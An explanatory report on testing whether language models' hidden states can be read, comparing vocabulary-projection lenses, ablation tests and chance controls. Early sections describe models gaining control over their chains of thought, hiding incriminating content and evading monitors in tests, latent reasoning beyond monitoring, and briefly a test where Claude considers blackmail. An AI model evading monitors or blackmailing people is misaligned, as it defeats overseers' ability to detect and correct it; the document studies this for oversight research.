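# Testing whether intermediate representations in language models are interpretable

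## What is being tested: hidden states, words and three claims about them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it scores every word or word fragment that could come next, adds one of the likely ones to the passage and repeats the process. To compute the scores, it performs many rounds of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Engineers do not decide what these numbers represent. Their meaning emerges during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts the program over huge amounts of text until it predicts well. The procedure does not label the numbers.

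Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model stand for. One approach is to translate the numbers into words, delete some of the numbers while the model is running, and check whether the model can still do what it did before. If it still answers questions correctly with only the translated part left, people may be able to read what goes on inside it, depending on what "read" means. The word could mean at least three things here.

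### From text to hidden states

Today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and altering such models, give a compact account of how they work. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks each token up in a table and finds a vector there, that is, a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at some position, then

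$$h_{\text{mid}} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}_\ell(h_{\text{mid}}).$$

(The full formulas also rescale the vector along the way, a step that Zhang and colleagues leave out for simplicity.)

A hidden state is the vector $h_\ell$ at one token position after one layer. Many papers call it the residual-stream activation, where the "residual stream" is the running total that the layers add to. A hidden state is therefore a sum of contributions from everything that came before it, which is why it makes sense to try to separate it into parts.

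After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the hidden state, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. This gives the final hidden state a built-in translation into words, which the hidden states of the middle layers lack because the model never applies $W_U$ to them.

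### A question about a spider

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which a good model continues with "8". If each of its eleven words is one token, a model with 80 layers computes 880 hidden states before it produces the "8". In the earliest layers, the hidden state at "webs" encodes little more than the word itself, while in the last layer the state at "is" gives "8" the top score.

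It seems the model has to get from webs to a spider, and from the spider to its legs, somewhere between the question and the answer, though the word "spider" appears in neither.

The model may instead have learned to go directly from webs to eight legs, without representing a spider in between, because its training text contained so many sentences about both. The output would be "8" either way. To find out whether any of the 880 hidden states contains something that can fairly be called "spider", and whether the answer depends on it, researchers have to examine the states.

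### Why the written reasoning is not enough

A language model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so on harder problems it writes intermediate results as text and takes them in again as input (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). This text, the chain of thought, is easier to inspect than hidden states because people and automatic monitors can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring it as a promising way to oversee AI systems, but warns that this misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

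The warning has held up fairly well. In March 2026 OpenAI still found models surprisingly bad at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, and took this as a sign that they might also be bad at hiding things there. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, so that evidence does not show that it does this in ordinary use. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecasts more broadly that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they scale, though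 the forecast rests on two proxies that the researchers call imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release tests that point in the same direction.

Some reasoning is also never written out. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, describes how part of Astra sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times without producing any text between passes. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited this design so that the reasoning stays legible. Latent reasoning models, the subject of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), go further and feed hidden states back in place of written steps. Even an ordinary model can answer the spider question without a scratchpad.

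### The test in four steps

1. Researchers translate the hidden state into words. They use a vocabulary projection, which is any method that gives each vocabulary token a score for a given hidden state, so that the top few tokens can serve as a description of it. The crudest version applies $W_U$ to a middle layer as though it were the last one. For the spider sentence one would hope to find "spider" near the top of the list.

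2. They split the hidden state in two. The readable part is the component that the chosen method expresses in terms a person can name. The remainder is whatever is left when they subtract the readable part, so that the two add up to the original vector.

3. They remove one of the two. This is ablation: replacing part of a hidden state with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many other texts, while the model runs. The later layers then carry on from the altered state.

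4. They measure how well the model does its task and compare the result with its normal score. The share of performance that survives, counted from a floor such as the score for blind guessing, is the retained performance.

Each step involves a choice that can change the outcome. For example, many concepts take several tokens to write, so a list of single tokens can at best hint at them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. A different translation method would also divide the readable part from the remainder differently. Ablation involves choices too. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses a general recipe for intervening on hidden states that has three parts: an operation, the state or component to which researchers apply it, and a measure of the effect. Researchers who report that a model "survived ablation"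 without specifying all three convey very little.

### Three claims

Calling a model's hidden states interpretable could mean three things. The decodability claim is that a method can recover the content from the hidden states more reliably than chance. The use claim is that the model relies on the content the method recovers. The completeness claim is that the model relies on nothing else.

For the spider sentence, decodability means that "spider" appears in the translation of some middle layer. Use means that the model reaches "8" through whatever the method detects when it prints "spider". Completeness means that nothing else in the hidden state matters for reaching "8". Someone can accept decodability and reject use, or accept both and reject completeness. The people who care most about monitoring need something close to completeness, because a monitor that reads only part of what drives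 a model's behavior can miss something important.

A model doesn't always use the content that can be decoded from its hidden states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given short passages of prose, without being told their language, and set four kinds of task. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the translated hidden states at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish ones. Across eight passages, swapping the decoded word made a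 difference in two kinds of task and had almost no effect in the other two.

Since the model continued in Spanish, it must have used something other than the component that the researchers exchanged. They exchanged it only at the tokens of the question, so the model may have picked up the language from the passage, where "Spanish" was still readable.

A second experiment in the same study counts more directly against completeness. The model had to continue a text with line breaks at a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines at about the right column. No numbers appeared in the translated hidden states, and when the researchers changed the number components at every position, the line breaks stayed where they were. Yet when they asked the model outright for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.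 So the information was available all along, and for the purpose of breaking lines the model used it in a form that the method could not read. (Or could not read yet: a better method might find it.)

There is also good evidence for the claim about use. When researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, Claude's answer changes from 8 to 6. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the point to models that take images as well as text. The researchers showed a model national flags and asked about the capital of the country, so the model had to go from flag to country to capital. In a set of 40 such cases, altering the components related to the country could be enough to redirect the final answer, and also altering those for the capital gave better control. The researchers conclude that decoded concepts take part in the computation rather than merely sitting on a "display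 board". These results don't settle the claim about completeness, because a component can steer an answer even when many others contribute to it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Of the four steps, translation, together with a check against chance, tests only decodability. Splitting the state settles none of the three claims. In the Claude study, the readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states, which is a measure of how much they differ from one another, but a component's share of the variance doesn't show how much it matters to the task. Evidence about use and completeness has to come from ablation and measurement, and what that evidence shows depends on which part the researchers remove.

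In a necessity test, researchers remove only the readable part. If the score falls sharply, and an equally large cut in a random direction lowers it much less, the readable part was necessary for the task, which is evidence of use. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the readable part. If the score stays high, the readable part was enough for the task, which bears on completeness.

The necessity and sufficiency tests can give different results. A hidden state might carry "spider" twice, once in readable form and once in a form that the method misses, with either copy enough for the model to answer "8". The model would then still answer "8" after the removal of either the readable part or the remainder, so the readable part is sufficient but not necessary. Researchers who ran only the necessity test might wrongly conclude that the model had no use for the readable copy, and those who ran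 only the sufficiency test might wrongly conclude that the hidden state contained nothing else. If instead the readable part identifies the animal and the remainder carries the information that the question is about legs, removing either one ruins the answer, so each part is necessary and neither is sufficient.

A good score on a sufficiency test does not establish completeness, because the readable part can be enough for the task without being all that the model uses. Passing both tests is stronger evidence, since the remainder then cannot have produced the answer alone. But the remainder may still have made "8" more probable without changing which digit ranked first, and a score that counts only right answers would not reflect this. The result also holds only for the task tested. A model that can count a spider's legs using only its readable part may still need the remainder to break a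 line in the right place.

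## Choosing a method that turns a hidden state into words

A sufficiency test keeps the readable part of a hidden state and deletes the rest, so its result depends on the vocabulary projection, which determines what counts as readable. A poor projection can miss a concept such as "spider" and leave it in the part to be deleted. Deleting that part then ruins the model's answer, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model reasons in a form nobody can read.

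The three best-known projections all end with the steps that the model performs after its last layer, which are to rescale the vector (written "norm" below), multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and apply the softmax. They differ in what they do to the hidden state before that.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does nothing to the hidden state beforehand:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

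(A "logit" is a token's score before the softmax.) The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after $\ell$ added nothing. The method involves no training, just one matrix multiplication.

Applying the final matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the model can work because that state is a partial sum of the final hidden state, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the later layers make only small corrections, the matrix should give roughly the right words for the partial sum too.

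But a middle layer need not store "spider" in the direction that $W_U$ associates with "spider". The model can use one direction at layer 20 and convert it to another by layer 70. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) calls this representational drift. It reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open-weight model, and also failed to give plausible predictions with BLOOM, another open-weight model.

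### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to train a small translator for each layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_\ell$, adds a constant vector $b_\ell$, and adds the result to the original:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

*LatentLens* (2026), a study of language models that take images as input, gives the training recipe. $W_\ell$ starts at zero, so the linear part of the translator initially leaves the hidden state as it is. Training then adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

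$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, q_{\text{lens}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own distribution over the next token and $q_{\text{lens}}$ is the one that the lens produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions lie apart and is zero when they are the same.

By this measure the tuned lens does what its designers wanted, with predictions much closer to the model's final output than those of the logit lens. But rewarding the lens for anticipating the output also trains it to suppress the unspoken steps a researcher may be looking for. Suppose the hidden state just before the answer to the spider question contains a clear trace of "spider". The objective penalizes a lens that prints "spider" there, because the model is about to output "8".

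The extra training that a tuned lens needs doesn't always make its output more readable than the logit lens's. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million hidden states at image positions and counted how many gave interpretable words. The share was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens on one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and lower on the other three.

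### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), the study of Claude that the spider example comes from. They describe a hidden state by its effect on the model's later outputs.

Take one prompt and nudge the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position $t'$, which may be the same position or a later one, by approximately

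$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta.$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit change in the $j$-th number of the earlier state.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general disposition to say a word and the use it makes of the concept in that particular context. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues average over all pairs of positions with $t' \geq t$ and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

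$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t,t'}\big], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $D_{t,t'}$ is the Jacobian for one pair of positions in one prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the method reduces to the logit lens. The top words are those that the hidden state would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to output at the current position or a later one. "Spider" can therefore rank high even when the model never outputs it.

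Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction that corresponds to one token. Researchers can use these directions both to read a hidden state and to alter it, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant". Sparse combinations of these directions make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recipe stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Other changes to the recipe made little difference, and as few as ten prompts were enough for this lens to outperform the other two.

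There is also a gap in the reasoning. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state, which isn't small. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask when this is legitimate. They write $f(h)$ for the average of the present and future final states that follow from a hidden state $h$, and look for the matrix that best approximates $f$ across all hidden states, in the sense of the smallest squared error. Ordinary regression gives that matrix as $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. A classical identity due to the statistician Charles Stein then implies that, if hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution,

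$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

So in the Gaussian case the average of all the local slopes is the best global slope, and the lens is entitled to use it on whole hidden states. Real hidden states are not Gaussian and $f$ is curved, and each departure adds an error. On Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the final layer. That would explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers, where most of the nonlinear computation is still to come. (They describe the work as unfinished.)

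Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and their own method as causal. Yan and colleagues' result weakens this contrast. In the Gaussian case, one can compute the average Jacobian from correlations between hidden states and outputs, without perturbing the model. Some contrast remains, because the proof assumes later outputs depend on only one hidden state, and in a real model they depend on many.

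### The three lenses on the same job

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. To answer each prompt, the model should compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. They read the hidden states at one chosen position and checked whether the concept was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first.

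The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, order of arithmetic operations, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on word associations and rhyme, where the next token at the chosen position was only a period or a line break.

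Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a question that leads through the planet Mars to the answer "red". They report depth as a percentage, so layer 50 is halfway up. As the layers progress, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked below the coming answer at some layers. Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead, as its training objective would suggest.

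They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On the multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian-lens direction for the intermediate word changed Claude's output distribution about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions also redirected the answer substantially more often, in models of three sizes. These results seem to be better evidence than the word lists, because a lens can produce the right word without finding the direction that the model uses in its computation.

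The ranking is different for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, which is fair given what they want from a lens, but it also means that which lens is better depends on its purpose.

Where the lenses agree depends on depth:

- In roughly the first third of the layers, no two of them agree on the top word, and none gives meaningful output. The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens here, but almost all of that advantage comes from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. It therefore reveals nothing about the particular hidden state.
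- Between about layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens begins to find intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses.
- From about layer 62 to 92, the logit lens catches up and its output converges on that of the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens still differs from both.
- In the last few layers, all three give the model's next token.

This comparison warrants some caution because the inventors of the winning method ran it and picked the side-by-side examples to illustrate the faults of the other two methods, and because every intermediate was a single token. The inventors also say that the logit lens captures much of the same content and is very useful in practice.

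### Checks on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have tried the Jacobian lens on smaller open models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 layers. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, its list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens therefore shows the animal about five layers earlier, which is useful but less dramatic than if the logit lens had produced only noise.

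*JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a single Mac, reports a wider gap. The answer to its test sentence is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranks it around 50,000th to 120,000th in the middle layers, and the word doesn't show up with that lens until about layer 22.

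"Paris" is a weak target, though. It is the answer to the question, so a lens that only predicted the model's final output would do just as well. The tower is also in Paris, so a model could represent the word without first identifying the country as France. The ranks of "France" are more informative. It ranked first at layer 6 of the smallest model and just below "Paris" in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b.

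*JLence* also records how often each lens's top word matches the model's own next word. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the logit lens ties with or beats the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On the seven-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens leads. At layer 19, for instance, it matches 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In the Claude study, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the output. The ranking may differ between models, so a team planning an ablation would benefit from repeating the comparison on its own model.

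The Jacobian lens also recovers more on some tasks than on others. Yan and colleagues measured how often an intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten across all layers and positions of Qwen3-8B. Recall was 40.1 for multilingual prompts, 16.6 for multi-step questions and 4.7 for associations. Most of the average Jacobian comes from a small share of position pairs. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the mean score over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but with only the strongest 1% it fell to 16.5. The standard lens is therefore not the best possible one, and a better average may recover some of what it misses.

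Other researchers have begun to use the method routinely. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies it to directions in the model's vector space instead of individual hidden states, and lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each direction. Such use shows that the method is convenient but doesn't establish its accuracy.

### Concepts longer than one token

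All three lenses show concepts longer than one token only as fragments. In a test where Claude considers blackmailing someone, the Jacobian lens gives "black" and "ext". For "photosynthesis" it gives "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail may take "black" to mean the color. *J-Space* also points out that the same concept can appear as several near-duplicate tokens, including translations, and that a word with several meanings is ambiguous.

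Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens, which gives a direction to any word on a list drawn up in advance. Theirs had about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that end just before $w$ would come. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, subtract the average $\mu$ over the other words, and correct for the directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway:

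$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states and $\lambda$ a small stabilizing constant. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where $w$ comes next from those where it doesn't.

On 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concept had one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse as the concepts got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It also made new swaps possible. For example, when the researchers swapped "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for the first tokens of the two names could not produce this change.

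Stein's identity implies that the template lens would approximate the Jacobian lens if hidden states were Gaussian. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does, which suggests that measuring causal effects improves the Jacobian lens. A few words also appear repeatedly in the template lens's output for texts unrelated to them, and adding each new word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

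### Methods that return sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate, so some methods return free text. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on the text they want to study and save one hidden state. They then run it on a second prompt such as "The meaning of X is:", replace the hidden state at "X" with the saved one, and let the model finish the sentence. This needs no training and can produce a phrase of any length. However, it requires a full text generation for every hidden state, and researchers have to choose the second prompt and the layer at which to insert the saved state.

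The bigger problem is that a language model finishes the sentence whatever vector it receives, and an invented sentence can be harder to recognize as a failure than a list of nonsensical words. When Jacobi and Niv inserted the output of a single feed-forward block at the word "Wales", in a text about a British princess, they got "Tesla, Car Company". When they multiplied the same vector by a larger number, they got "Royalty Title of a Woman". They infer that the signal had been too weak, and they may be right. But their software searches through many amplification strengths for the best one, and they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense for the text. Trying enough settings will usually produce a sensible answer, whether or not the vector contained it.

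Trained decoders can also invent content. Text autoencoders train one model to describe a hidden state and a second to rebuild it from the description. Gurnee and colleagues worry that the second model can learn to use statements that have no basis in the hidden state. Their own method, the oracle lens, keeps the second model fixed. The first model proposes phrases, the second turns each phrase into a direction, and the first is rewarded according to how well a combination of these directions matches the hidden state. When applied to code with a bug, the method produced "delete keys while iterating", which correctly described the bug. They suspect that this design invents less, but they do not report a measurement of it. The method requires two additional trained models, and its phrases account for an average of 31% of the variance of the hidden states (after a rescaling that evens out the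 different directions).

### What a failed projection means

Suppose a model answers correctly, but "spider" appears nowhere in the lens's output. The model may have found the answer without representing a spider, it may represent one in a direction that the lens doesn't translate, or the concept may have no single token. The output doesn't show which explanation is right.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, produced a case in which the intermediate result was certainly there. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a two-step puzzle made of 50 meaningless symbols. A random table combines the symbols $x_1$ and $x_2$ into an intermediate symbol $b$, and a second random table combines $b$ with $x_3$ into the answer:

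$$b = f_1(x_1, x_2), \qquad t = f_2(b, x_3).$$

In the standard version, the training examples showed the three inputs and the answer but not the intermediate $b$. In cases where the model learned to solve new combinations, its hidden states at $x_2$ formed clusters, with similar vectors for inputs that lead to the same $b$. Interventions confirmed that the model used these states to get the answer.

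These clusters did not necessarily line up with the vocabulary, so the logit lens could miss them. The symbol $b$ had its own vocabulary entry, but nothing in training pushed the model to connect its internal cluster for $b$ with that entry. Chang and colleagues report that this alignment comes from training on partial results, meaning extra examples with the input $x_1, x_2$ and the correct output $b$.

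In a harder version of the puzzle, where $x_2$ also enters the second step directly, even the clusters for $b$ failed to form. After very long training on nearly all possible combinations, the model reached 96% accuracy, but its hidden states clustered by $b$ and $x_2$ together, with no common representation of $b$. A lens that relies on one direction per word would find no direction for $b$ in such a model, although the model can do the task. When Chang and colleagues trained the model to write out $b$ before the answer, its hidden states still depended partly on $x_2$.

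It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Ordinary text often includes partial results, as when people writing about webs mention spiders. Training on such text would encourage a model to store the idea of a spider in a form close to the word. It would do so less for quantities that people rarely write down, such as the number of characters in a line, which the Jacobian lens missed in the line-break experiment.

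A blank or garbled result is only weak evidence about the model, because the lens may not suit that model. To investigate, researchers can try a second lens, or sort the hidden states by the supposed intermediate and see whether they form clusters, as Chang and colleagues did. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to detect one concept. If the probe succeeds where the lens fails, the hidden state contains the information but the lens didn't translate it correctly.

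### What speaks for each method

The logit lens is the natural place to start. It has no fitted parameters, so researchers can't tune it until the output looks good, and in later layers it finds much of what the Jacobian lens finds. A clear result from the logit lens, such as "spider", is useful evidence, but failing to find a concept in the first half of the model is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

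The tuned lens is the best of the three for finding how early a model's answer becomes predictable. It is a poor choice for dividing a hidden state into a readable part and a remainder, because it can put the final answer in the readable part at a layer where the model is still using "spider".

The case for the Jacobian lens is strongest when the aim is to find unstated intermediate concepts and then intervene on them. It needs general text but no labels, and it is quick to compute. Using small samples of text, *JLence* took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for one with nine billion. The evidence for its advantage comes mainly from its inventors, and the checks on open models cover a handful of examples and one unfinished study. If the concepts are longer than a token and the team can list them beforehand, the template lens is worth the extra effort,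 provided someone checks it for skipping ahead.

Free-text methods are most useful for suggesting what to look for. A phrase from Patchscopes can point to a concept that nobody had thought of, and a lens or an intervention can then test it. But Patchscopes returns only text, which can't be used to ablate the readable part of a hidden state. Ablation requires a direction to subtract, and the lenses assign one to each word.

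## Checking that the decoded words are better than chance

Before researchers delete the direction for "spider", they need to know that the hidden state represented that concept. Seeing the word in a lens's output isn't enough, because it could appear there by chance. The spider sentence has 880 hidden states, so top-10 lists for all of them contain 8,800 entries. Someone who knows that "spider" is an intermediate step to the answer will look for it among them, and will probably also accept "spiders", "arachnid" or the German "Spinne". If the word appears only at layer 45, they could easily conclude that the model represents the spider at that layer.

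### How often a word appears by luck

Take a lens that detects nothing and prints $k$ random tokens for each hidden state, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A particular token then appears in any one list with probability $k/V$. If a reader inspects $N$ lists and accepts any of $m$ different tokens, the probability of at least one hit is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)^{mN}.$$

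With top-10 lists and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this gives:

| Hidden states inspected | "spider" only | Any of 20 related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 80 (all layers, one position) | 0.8% | 15% |
| 880 (all layers, 11 positions) | 8.4% | 83% |
| 8,000 (all layers, 100 positions) | 55% | nearly 100% |

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to appear and that the lists are independent, but neither is true of a real model. Neighboring layers differ only by what one layer adds, so their lists overlap, and 80 layers amount to far fewer than 80 independent draws. This makes a lucky hit rarer than in the table. But when one occurs, it tends to persist for several layers, so a run of hits is weaker evidence than the same number of independent hits.

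The error from the other assumption can be much larger. A text about webs makes words about animals and threads more likely at many positions, even if the model never uses "spider" as a step towards "8". Researchers therefore have to measure the chance rate on real lists. The table only shows how quickly that rate can grow.

### Deciding in advance what counts

The easiest control is to write down, before looking at any output, the target tokens, the layers and positions, and the rank that counts as a hit.

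Without this check, chance results can look like real ones, as a well-known example from neuroscience shows. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the hidden states still correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether the review was positive.

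The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 880 lists, a 5% level becomes about 0.0057% per list. A top-10 hit has a 0.01% probability by chance, which is above that threshold, so only ranks one to five would count. The correction works even when the lists overlap, but it needs the right chance rate for a single list.

### Mismatched targets and control tasks

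Researchers can estimate how often a lens would succeed by chance by scoring the decoded words for one prompt against the concepts that belong to other prompts. Suppose a lens finds the right concept for 40 questions out of 100, and still gets 30 matches after the concepts are shuffled among the questions. Most of its success then has nothing to do with the particular question. A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low score, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests models for knowledge of geography, uses the average of ten shuffles.

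This kind of control became common through work on trained probes. A probe with enough capacity can memorize its way to a high score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each probe a second job that it could do only by memorizing. The real task was to label the part of speech of each word, using 45 labels. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every context, so that "cat" might always get label 17. They defined

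$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They ran the probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with these results in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

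The 1,000-unit probe is the most accurate by 0.1 points, but it learned meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, which helps the probe learn both real and meaningless labels.

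That explanation also points to a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built by prompting a language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. It would rank as the worst of the probes compared if judged by selectivity, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. Each random label depends on the word's identity, so a hidden state that makes the word easy to identify also makes its label easier to predict. A low selectivity score is therefore ambiguous, though a high one is still reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

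The logit lens has no trained parts, so it can't memorize anything, but a person reading its word list can connect almost any ten words to almost any question. Comparing the words with mismatched targets shows how much of a result comes from the reader making such connections.

A mismatch has to preserve whatever could produce a hit for an uninteresting reason. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and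 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Similarly, a fair mismatch for "spider" is "ant" from another question about legs, because an unrelated word like "parliament" would be too easy to beat.

### Networks with random weights

Even if the decoded words match the correct targets clearly better than mismatched ones, the difference might come entirely from the input text and the vocabulary rather than from what the model learned. Researchers can check this by running the same analysis on an untrained model.

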